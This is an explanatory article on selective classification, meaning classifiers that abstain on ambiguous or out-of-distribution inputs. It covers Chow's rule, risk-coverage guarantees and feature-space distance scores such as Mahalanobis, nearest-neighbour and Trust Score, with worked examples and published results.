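# Selective classification: classifiers that reject inputs far from their training data

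## Classifiers that may refuse to answer

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a tissue scan. Most classifiers return a label for every input, even those they classify badly. Selective classification adds one more possible output, "no answer", which leaves the case to a person, a slower model or a further test. Researchers also call it classification with a reject option, classification with abstention, or selective prediction.

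The idea dates from the 1950s. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing, given that worn print and noise in the device corrupt the signal. A second paper by Chow, from 1970, related the rejection rate to the error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace most later work on rejection to these two papers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks. One of their examples is an automatic driving system that hands control back to the driver before it reaches a situation it cannot manage.

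A label can be doubtful because the input resembles several classes at once, or because it resembles nothing in the training data. These problems are unrelated, and a score that detects one can miss the other.

### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier is a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f predicts a label for an input x, and the selector g outputs 1 or 0. The system gives the prediction f(x) if g(x) = 1 and withholds it if g(x) = 0. In practice, g usually compares a score with a threshold and accepts the input if the score is high enough. Rejecting an input, or abstaining on it, means only that the system withholds the prediction. The input may still be ordinary and the withheld label correct.

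Geifman and El-Yaniv measure such a pair by two quantities, both relative to the distribution P that generates the inputs and their labels. Coverage is the probability that the selector accepts an input, φ = E_P[g(x)]. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs:

R(f, g) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ

Here y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

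If a selector accepts 850 of 1,000 images and the classifier mislabels 17 of those 850, coverage is 85% and selective risk is 17/850, or 2%. Older papers often divide by all inputs instead, which would give 1.7%. If the classifier would mislabel 65 of the 1,000 images when forced to label them all, then 48 of those errors are among the 150 rejected images, and the selector has withheld 102 correct labels to prevent 48 wrong ones. These proportions are realistic for the networks of 2017.

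Moving the threshold changes both selective risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Its shape depends on how well the score ranks inputs. If the score were random, rejection would remove right and wrong predictions in equal proportion, and the curve would be flat at 6.5%. A perfect score would rank all 65 mistakes lowest, so the risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 93.5% and then climb. The curves for real scores fall between these two. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) calls the distance from the perfect curve the selective-classification gap and splits it into five parts: label noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors, statistical noise from finite samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so any rescaling that keeps the order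 leaves the curve unchanged, even if it turns badly inflated scores into accurate probabilities.

### Chow's rule

To set the threshold, Chow assigned a loss to each error, rejection and correct recognition, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection.

Fix an input x and write p(y | x) for the probability that its correct label is y. If the system answers, its best choice is the label with the largest probability, p_max, and that choice is wrong with probability 1 − p_max. Answering therefore costs 1 − p_max on average, and rejecting costs c. Rejection is cheaper when

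1 − p_max > c, that is, when p_max < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. If a misdiagnosis is twenty times as bad as a referral to a specialist, c is 0.05 and the system should refer every patient whose most probable diagnosis has a probability below 0.95. With two classes, p_max cannot fall below 0.5, so a system with c at 0.5 or above should always answer.

Other authors restated the rule over the next thirteen years. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and gave the case in which every error has the same loss and every rejection has the same smaller loss. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote the rule for two classes as a threshold t on the larger probability, with t set by the relative losses for error and rejection. In the derivation for the losses above, class frequencies enter through p(y | x) and the threshold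 stays at 1 − c, so the derivation does not support Rabanser's statement that the threshold also depends on class frequencies.

Chow also considered a user who cannot say how bad a rejection is compared with an error, but who can reject a certain share of inputs and wants the fewest errors at that share. Each rejected input removes an expected 1 − p_max errors, so the same ordering works here, and the user rejects inputs from the lowest p_max upwards until reaching that share. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to use risk and coverage for a similar reason, since in many applications nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of an error. They give the example of disengaging an autopilot.

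Chow's rule assumes that p(y | x) is known, but a trained model only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when these estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a model overstates its probabilities for just one class, that class can then have a stricter threshold without causing extra rejections in the others.

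### The softmax score

In a neural network the usual stand-in for p_max comes from the last layer. For each class k the network computes a number z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

s_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest s_k is the confidence score. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the score is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. Geifman and El-Yaniv call this score the softmax response. They acknowledge that some researchers object to reading it as a probability, but reply that a selector only needs the score to rank inputs sensibly.

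The softmax score worked well as a ranking in their experiments, which compared it with Monte Carlo dropout. That method runs the same input through the network many times with random units switched off and takes the variance of the output as a sign of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the two risk-coverage curves were almost identical. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the softmax score was clearly better. At 60% coverage, the accepted images had an error rate of about 10%, against more than 20% for dropout. The softmax score also requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

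The weakness comes from the softmax formula, which uses only the differences between logits. Logits of −96, −99 and −100 give exactly the same score as 4, 1 and 0, so the score omits anything the general level of the logits might reveal about an input that fits no class. The scores must also sum to 1 over the known classes, which do not include "none of these". Rabanser notes that researchers have found the softmax response overconfident on both ambiguous and unrecognizable inputs.

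Other selectors learn to abstain during training. SelectiveNet, also by Geifman and El-Yaniv, trains a separate output for g alongside the classifier, with a target coverage. Self-adaptive training adds an extra class for abstention and teaches the network to use it on training examples where its predictions stay uncertain. The same procedure certifies a threshold for all of these selectors because it doesn't depend on how the score is computed.

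### A guarantee from held-out data

A threshold that gives a 2% error rate on one labelled sample may give a higher one on another. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the true selective risk with labelled data held out from training.

Start with one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at this held-out sample. Suppose n of the held-out inputs pass it and the classifier mislabels k of them. If the true selective risk is b, the number of errors among the n inputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability b. The upper bound is the value of b at which k or fewer errors would be a surprise of size δ:

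Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) counts the ways to pick j inputs out of n. The true selective risk exceeds this solution with probability at most δ, over the luck of the held-out draw.

With no errors, only the j = 0 term remains and the equation becomes (1 − b)^n = δ. To certify a selective risk of at most 5% at 95% confidence, the user needs 0.95^n to be at most 0.05. It is 0.051 at n = 58 and 0.0485 at n = 59, so the user needs 59 accepted inputs without an error. In the example of the 1,000 images, 17 errors among 850 accepted inputs give an upper bound of about 3% on the risk, one percentage point above the observed rate.

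The certificate is no longer valid if the user tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the one that looks best. Each threshold has a 5% chance of looking better than it is, and the chance that at least one of twenty does may be far larger. The standard correction is to compute each bound with a failure probability of δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds tried and δ is the total failure probability allowed.

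Geifman and El-Yaniv keep k small with a binary search, which they call selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR. The procedure sorts the m held-out inputs by score and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target risk, the search moves to a lower threshold and accepts more inputs; if not, it moves to a higher one. It needs ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, which is 13 for a sample of 5,000, so each bound uses δ/13 and the number of error-free inputs required rises from 59 to 109. The theorem guarantees the bound that the search returns at the end, which can be far from the target when the score ranks inputs very badly.

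They tested SGR with δ = 0.001 on networks of the time, using half of each validation set to choose the threshold and the other half to check it. A top-5 prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

| Data and network | Target risk | Coverage on the test half | Selective risk on the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
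| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, top-1 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The measured risk stayed below the certified bound in every reported experiment, but coverage varied. A 2% risk target required rejecting about 15% of the images on CIFAR-10, where the network's error rate was 6.5% before any rejection, and almost 80% on CIFAR-100. A classifier can always obtain this kind of guarantee by rejecting nearly everything, provided enough accepted inputs remain to compute a bound.

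SGR is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, and states that the bound, known in statistics as the Clopper–Pearson bound, holds for a fixed threshold. In their proof, Geifman and El-Yaniv treat each threshold in the search as fixed, although SGR takes its thresholds from the sample and uses the error counts to choose the next one.

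In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) avoid the difficulty by fixing a grid of thresholds in advance, for instance the 1,001 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For each threshold they test the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds the target, using the exact binomial probability as the p-value. Dividing δ by 1,001 would raise the number of error-free inputs required from 59 to 194. Their more efficient method starts with the strictest threshold and works downwards, testing each one at the full δ and stopping at the first that fails. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure must first certify the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. However, the order must not depend on the data, and an unlucky failure near the start ends the search.

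More recent work gives different guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) picks the smallest threshold that controls the risk on the calibration data, and bounds the resulting error by the stability of that choice. It targets an error probability averaged over draws of the calibration sample, whereas SGR's bound holds for all but a fraction δ of samples. The paper rewrites the condition "selective risk at most α" as a condition on an average loss, where the loss is 1 for an accepted error, 0 for an accepted correct answer and α for a rejection. These are Chow's costs with c = α. The problem is awkward because a stricter threshold can either raise or lower the loss on an input, by replacing a 0 or a 1 with α. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for certifying only the selective risk,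 and offers a certificate that also covers the acceptance probability and the usefulness of the deployed system.

### When the test inputs come from elsewhere

The theorem of Geifman and El-Yaniv assumes that the held-out examples are drawn independently from P, and it bounds the selective risk under P. The certificate applies to the inputs that the system receives after release only if their distribution, Q, equals P.

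Selective risk can rise even when nothing about any single input changes. Suppose the selector accepts two sorts of scan, clear ones with an error rate of 1% and grainy ones with an error rate of 10%. Under P, 90% of accepted scans are clear, so the selective risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. At a second hospital with an older machine, 90% of accepted scans are grainy, so the selective risk is 9.1%. The classifier, the threshold and the correct diagnosis for every scan have not changed. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs have a different distribution at test time but the correct label of each input (or its probability, where the label is uncertain) stays the same. Other kinds of shift alter the relation between input and label, as when a new disease produces scans that previously indicated a different diagnosis.

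Inputs from the training distribution P are in-distribution, and inputs from another distribution Q are out-of-distribution, or OOD. P and Q may overlap almost entirely, as they do with the two hospitals, and then it is hard to tell which hospital a single scan came from. OOD detection decides whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution. Shift detection takes a sample of inputs and decides whether their distribution differs from P.

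A confidence score can be used to reject unfamiliar inputs only if the model is less confident away from its training data. Rabanser warns that confidence estimates can become unreliable under distribution shift, so a selector may abstain too often or accept inputs from outside the training distribution. Bad training can cause this, but it can also happen when the classifier uses the exact probabilities.

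### Two bell curves

Let there be two classes of equal frequency and a single measurement x. In class A the measurement follows the normal distribution N(−1, 1), with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In class B it follows N(1, 1). By Bayes' theorem the odds of B against A are the ratio of the two densities,

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x),

so the probability of class B is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). The best classifier answers B for positive x and A for negative x, and errs on 15.9% of inputs.

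At x = 0 each class has probability 0.5, so no classifier can do better than a coin toss, even though the combined density of the data is highest there. At x = 10 the probability of class B is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, but the point lies 9 standard deviations from the nearer mean, and a training set of any practical size would contain nothing like it.

Now compare two selectors. A confidence rule with c = 0.1 accepts an input if its largest class probability is at least 0.9. A simple distance rule accepts it if it lies within 3 standard deviations of the nearer mean. (Practical distance scores work on the many features inside a network, but the principle is the same.)

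| x | Largest class probability | Distance to the nearer mean | Confidence rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | rejects | accepts |
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 1.5 | accepts | accepts |
| 10 | almost 1 | 9 | accepts | rejects |

On inputs from P, the confidence rule works as Chow intended. It rejects everything between −1.1 and 1.1, which leaves a coverage of 48% and lowers the selective risk from 15.9% to 3.7%. The distance rule is useless for filtering out errors under P in this example. It accepts 99.9% of the inputs, and the selective risk rises very slightly but still rounds to 15.9%, because the few inputs it rejects lie far out on either side, where the classifier is nearly always right.

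Whether the confidence rule is right to accept x = 10 depends on where the reading came from. If it came from one of the two classes, class B is almost certainly correct, and rejecting the reading would discard a good answer. The same holds under a pure covariate shift that makes large values more common. But if one reading in a million comes from a faulty sensor that returns any value between −20 and 20 with equal probability, a reading of 10 is about 50 billion times as likely to be faulty as genuine, because genuine readings almost never get that far. The probability of almost 1 for class B is still correct, but only on the assumption that the reading belongs to one of the two classes, and a faulty reading belongs to neither.

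More training data from P would not change the decisions at either point. The classes would still overlap at x = 0, and there would still be no data at x = 10. Poor calibration does not explain the disagreement between the two rules either, since the class probabilities in the example are exact.

### Ambiguous inputs, unfamiliar inputs and shifted samples

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts rejections by their cause. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label. The classes may overlap there, as they do around x = 0, or the model may have the wrong form, such as a straight boundary when a curve separates the classes. Novelty rejection, also called distance rejection, covers inputs very different from the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues say such inputs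 can come from situations missing from the training set, attacks designed to mislead the classifier, broken sensors, and gradual drift in the data.

How the selector can work depends on why it rejects an input. Novelty rejection only requires comparing the input with the training data, so the selector can filter inputs before they reach the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a separate filter suits any classifier and is easy to add to an existing one, but often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes. Ambiguity rejection requires information from the classifier, usually a confidence score, and the quality of that information limits how well it works.

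Rejecting an input as ambiguous means deciding that the system cannot choose safely between the known labels. Chow's rule makes this decision, and held-out examples from the training distribution P can certify it because they show the errors made under P.

Rejecting an input as unfamiliar means judging that the training data give no basis for an answer. Guarantees cover less for this kind of rejection. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guarantee that it would wrongly reject no more than 5% of in-distribution images. This limit is derived from labelled CIFAR-10 data and holds with a stated confidence. The detector also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet images, but the guarantee doesn't cover that rate, which was measured on only one outside dataset. The detector could miss images that look more like CIFAR-10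 far more often.

Conformal prediction, a method with error guarantees for sets of labels, can make both decisions for single inputs. It tests each possible label and keeps those that would make the input look typical enough beside earlier examples. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply it to two classes and accept an input only if exactly one label remains. They count a rejection as ambiguity if both labels remain and as novelty if neither does. In the example of the bell curves, suppose that strangeness is the distance from the mean of the proposed class, and that the procedure keeps a label if at least 5% of earlier examples were as strange. It then keeps both labels at x = 0, only B at x = 2.5, and neither at x = 10. But if strangeness means a low class probability, it keeps B at x = 10 and the system accepts the input. The procedure detects novelty only when the measure of strangeness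 includes some notion of distance.

Rejecting a whole sample as shifted differs from rejecting single inputs, because every input in a shifted sample may look normal on its own. In the bell-curve example, the measurements have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. A batch of 1,000 readings with an average of 0.5 need not contain a single unusual reading. But the average of 1,000 readings from P has a standard error of only about 0.045, so this batch's average is 11 standard errors from the expected 0. The batch has clearly shifted, but the test doesn't show how the shift affects the error rate. Under covariate shift, the error rate rises if the readings cluster near zero and falls below 1% if they cluster around 2.5.

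## Rejecting inputs by distance in a network's feature space

The distance rule in the bell-curve example used a single measurement. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar the images are. For example, if a picture is a row of 1,000 pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1), shifting the pattern one pixel to the side changes every pixel, though a person would see the same stripes. The straight-line distance between the original and shifted pictures is √1000, or about 31.6. A blank grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is only √250, or about 15.8, from the original.

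Distance-based selectors therefore usually compare the features that a trained network computes from the inputs. The feature vector h(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a constant. Training adjusts the earlier layers until these weighted sums separate the classes, so images of the same class tend to be close together in feature space even if their pixels have little in common.

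A distance score measures how far h(x) lies from the feature vectors of the training data, and the selector rejects inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. Users typically set the threshold so that the selector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, which requires no out-of-distribution examples. In most of the experiments below, the out-of-distribution inputs are images from another dataset that belong to none of the training classes.

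### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the feature vectors of each class as a cloud with the shape of a multivariate normal distribution. They compute the mean μ_c of each class c and a single covariance matrix S, which all classes share, from the N training vectors h_i with labels y_i:

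S = (1/N) · Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

The Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class c is then

M_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

and the distance score is the smallest M_c over all classes. (Strictly, this is a squared distance.) The inverse matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by the spread of the data, so a deviation of 2 counts for little where the training data vary widely and for a lot where they hardly vary.

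Lee and colleagues justify the normal shape by a link to the softmax function. If the clouds really are normal and the classes equally frequent, the probability of class c is proportional to exp(−M_c/2). Multiplying out M_c gives

hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

The term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each class, which is exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The argument doesn't work in reverse, since a softmax classifier can also separate clouds of other shapes. The Mahalanobis score keeps the hᵀS⁻¹h term that the softmax score loses, and this term grows as the feature vector moves away from every class.

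Here is an example small enough to compute by hand. A network has two features and eight training images. The four images of class A lie at (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and those of class B at (7, 2), (7, −2), (5, 2) and (5, −2). The class means are (0, 0) and (6, 0). Every image deviates from its class mean by 1 in the first feature and by 2 in the second, so the variances are 1 and 4, and the covariance between the features is zero. For a new point (a, b),

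M_A = a² + b²/4 and M_B = (a − 6)² + b²/4.

The point (2, 0) has M_A = 4 and M_B = 16, so its score is 4. The point (0, 4) also scores 4, because 16/4 = 4. But (2, 0) has moved towards the other class, while (0, 4) has moved along a feature with the same mean and spread in both classes.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, separate these two situations. They fit one more normal distribution to the whole training set without its labels, compute the distance M_0 to it, and subtract:

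R(x) = min_c M_c(x) − M_0(x)

This relative Mahalanobis distance is a form of likelihood ratio. In the example, the whole training set has mean (3, 0) and variances 10 and 4, so M_0 = (a − 3)²/10 + b²/4. Subtracting M_0 cancels the second feature. The point (2, 0) now scores 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 and (0, 4) scores 4 − 4.9 = −0.9. But because of the cancellation, (0, 10) also scores −0.9, although no training image has a second feature above 2.

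When a network has hundreds of features, those that familiar and foreign inputs share can dominate the distance. Ren and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as the foreign inputs. The foreign images deviated more than the familiar ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Both deviated about equally along the remaining directions, which therefore added to the total distance without helping to tell the images apart. Subtracting M_0 removed most of that contribution and raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%.

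### Distance to neighbours, and the Trust Score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether learned features are in fact normally distributed within each class, and rejected the assumption at the 5% level. Their own score assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, computes the distances from the new vector to all the training vectors, sorts them, and takes the k-th smallest:

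r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, with z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest training vector after scaling. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. Leaving the scaling aside and taking k = 2, the point (2, 0) in the example has its two nearest neighbours at (1, 2) and (1, −2), both √5 away, so it scores 2.24.

The scaling is essential on real networks. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than foreign ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose the training vectors are (3, 0) and (10, 0). A familiar image at (20, 0) is 10 away from its nearest neighbour, while a foreign image at (0, 2) is only 3.6 away. After every vector is scaled to length 1, these distances become 0 and 1.41. On ImageNet, scaling lowered the share of foreign images that the selector accepted by 61 percentage points.

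The Trust Score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, addresses a different problem, namely whether to believe a particular prediction. The procedure first removes from each class the fraction α of training points with the sparsest surroundings, since these may be outliers. For a new input it then finds the distance to the remaining points of the predicted class and the distance to those of the nearest other class, and divides:

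T(x) = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score above 1 means the predicted class is the nearest one. With no filtering, the point (2, 0) is √5 from class A and √13 from class B. The Trust Score is 1.61 if the classifier predicts A and 0.62 if it predicts B, so a prediction of B looks suspicious.

The table gives all four scores for five test points, assuming the classifier picks the class with the nearer mean. High values in the first three columns indicate an unfamiliar input, and low Trust Scores indicate a doubtful prediction.

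| Test point | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Second-nearest neighbour | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 3.9 | 2.24 | 1.61 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | −0.9 | 2.24 | 2.41 |
| (0, 10) | 25 | −0.9 | 8.06 | 1.17 |
| (12, 0) | 36 | 27.9 | 5.39 | 2.08 |

Mahalanobis distance ranks (12, 0) as stranger than (0, 10) because the first feature varies less within a class. The neighbour distance weights both features equally and reverses the order. The Trust Score is nearly as high for (12, 0) as for the ordinary point (1, 0), because (12, 0) is much nearer to class B than to class A. The score approaches 1 as a point moves further from both classes, but a point midway between them also scores 1, so a Trust Score near 1 does not show whether an input is foreign or ambiguous.

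Jiang and colleagues prove that, for large samples and classes with well-behaved margins, a high enough Trust Score implies that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label, and a low enough score implies that it disagrees. They point out that agreement does not guarantee correctness, because even the best classifier is often wrong where the classes overlap. The score can only flag answers that are unreasonable given the training data. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) uses the score as a stand-in for the correct label's rank in the classifier's list of labels, which is unknown at test time.

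### Results of the original papers

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as foreign images. The softmax score reached an AUROC of 89.9% and the plain Mahalanobis score 93.9%. The Mahalanobis score reached 99.1% when they also combined the distances from several layers of the network and adjusted each image slightly to lower its distance before scoring it.

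That last figure depends on information a user rarely has. They chose the size of the nudge and the weights of the layers using 1,000 foreign images from the same dataset as the test images. When they instead tuned on artificially perturbed training images, the share of house numbers detected with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, with the threshold still accepting 95% of familiar images. The method still beat its competitors under the same restriction.

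Sun and colleagues measured the opposite share, of foreign images wrongly accepted at the same kind of threshold. For networks with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average over five foreign datasets was 57.7% for the softmax score, 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for the neighbour distance. The averages conceal large swings. Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9% of the house numbers, against 28% for the neighbour distance, but 84% of the images from Places365, a collection of scenes, against 48%. Their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet vary as much:

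| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% |
| k-th neighbour | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

The neighbour distance beats the softmax score on average only because of the textures dataset. On the other three datasets it does slightly worse, accepting 68.9% of the foreign images against 66.6% for the softmax score. With contrastive training, which explicitly pulls the feature vectors of one class together, the neighbour distance accepted 38.5% of foreign images on average and a Mahalanobis method 63.2%. How well a distance works evidently depends as much on the features as on the formula.

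Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that their rule matches the optimal decision between familiar and foreign inputs. The theorem assumes that foreign feature vectors are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data, so it does not cover foreign inputs whose feature vectors fall inside those regions.

Ren and colleagues concentrated on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, as CIFAR-10 images resemble those of CIFAR-100. Far-OOD inputs, such as house numbers, look quite different. In networks trained from scratch, the relative distance raised AUROC by 1.2 to 15.9 percentage points over the plain distance. The largest gain was on genomic sequences, where the plain distance reached only 53.1%. On the two CIFAR tasks, the relative distance beat the softmax score by less than one point. Most of its advantage disappeared in large models that were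 pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on the task. For a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%.

A classifier can become more accurate while the plain Mahalanobis distance becomes worse at detecting inputs unlike its training data. In their experiment on the genomic data, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% during training, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy.

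### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all of these distances, mostly as baselines for newer methods. *MahaVar* (2026) traces their development from Lee and colleagues through the relative distance to Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method by Müller and Hein that scales features to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The scaling brings the features closer to the normal distribution that the formula assumes. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses Mahalanobis++ as its main comparison, alongside the softmax score and the neighbour distance. It uses no foreign images to fit or select anything, which is a stricter protocol than the one behind the 99.1% result from 2018.

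The plain Mahalanobis distance has held up worst in later tests. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) found that it performs poorly on the near-OOD tests of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark suite, and that adjusting the covariance matrix improves both the plain and relative versions. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites reports that such scores can fail even on simple synthetic tests.

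Researchers agree less about which score is best. According to *COMBOOD* (2026), the neighbour distance did best on both near and far inputs in OpenOOD's evaluation, among methods that leave the trained network unchanged. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write that simple scores such as the softmax maximum tend to match the state of the art even on more sophisticated benchmarks. These two claims rest on different benchmarks, and the ImageNet table above shows how much one dataset can change an average. *COMBOOD* claims to beat the neighbour distance in most settings, but cites an earlier standardized comparison in which no method won consistently.

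### Does far mean wrong?

A high AUROC in these tests means the score separates foreign images from familiar ones. To lower selective risk, the score must separate wrong predictions from right ones, which the distance rule in the bell-curve example failed to do.

In the eight-image example, the chance of misclassifying a distant input depends on its direction from the class mean. If the two clouds are normally distributed, the probability of class B is 1/(1 + exp((M_B − M_A)/2)). At (3, 0), midway between the classes, the Mahalanobis score is 9 and the classifier errs half the time. At (0, 10), the score is 25 and the chance of an error is about one in 65 million. Distance from the class mean increases as an input approaches the other class, where errors become more likely, but it also increases in every other direction, where the label may be clear.

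*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured how much this matters on real images. The preprint's ResNet-18, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, mislabelled 708 of the 10,000 test images. The preprint's distance score is simpler than the ones above. It standardizes each of the 512 features using the mean and standard deviation among correctly classified reference images, then takes the root-mean-square distance to the centroid, or average position, of the predicted class. The comparison also includes the entropy of the softmax output, −Σ_k s_k log s_k, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes, and a logistic regression that combines softmax confidence, entropy and distance into one estimate of the chance of error.

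| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted | Certified coverage, 1,000 calibration images | Certified coverage, 250 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.9230 | 8 | 283 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 281 | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Distance to predicted centroid | 0.8224 | 48 | 461 | 62.0% | none |
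| All three combined | 0.8814 | 34 | 286 | 80.6% | none |

The certified coverages are for a target risk of 5%. They use the binomial bound of Geifman and El-Yaniv, with the total failure probability of 0.05 divided among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With only 250 labelled images, no threshold on the distance or on the three-signal combination met the target, so the selector had to reject every image.

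Distance does contain information about errors. Its AUROC is well above 0.5, and misclassified images were on average further from their predicted centroid than correctly classified ones (0.71 against 0.56). But confidence ranked the errors much better. Adding distance to the other two signals made the ranking worse, which is more surprising, since a combination could in principle give distance no weight. Gogulapati suggests that distance repeats what confidence already contains, that logistic regression fits probabilities and not rankings, or that this particular distance is weak, but tested none of these explanations. Redundancy alone cannot explain the loss, because a redundant signal should leave the ranking roughly unchanged. The fitting method is a more plausible cause. The ranking worsened most among the most confident predictions, where confidence values are almost identical and a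 little noise from the distance can reorder them. The regression was also fitted on only 76 errors.

Gogulapati, an independent researcher, trained only one network, with one random seed, on one dataset. Resampling the test images puts the AUROC lost by adding distance between 0.035 and 0.049, but this interval covers only variation in the test sample, and a second training run could give a different result. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* contains no experiment with shifted data, so it leaves open whether distance would be useful for images unlike the training data. Its distance measure also ignores correlations between features, which the Mahalanobis distance accounts for.

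Older evidence suggests that a better distance would not have reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues tested the Trust Score for finding errors on five small tabular datasets with three types of classifier, and it consistently beat the classifiers' own confidence. On image networks, including one for CIFAR-10 with 93.6% accuracy, it brought little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. On a dataset of digits, its advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Gogulapati cites two larger comparisons of uncertainty scores on image classifiers that also found simple confidence scores hard to beat once the classifiers were well trained. Confidence is therefore the sensible default for finding errors on familiar images, and a distance score is worth adding only if it catches images unlike the training data.

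### Foreign inputs that land among the training data

Li and colleagues argue that distance in feature space cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs either. Training a network to separate a set of classes favors features that distinguish those classes, but does not favor any others. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in ways the network's features don't capture, its feature vector h(x) falls among those of familiar inputs, and any score computed from h(x) treats it as familiar.

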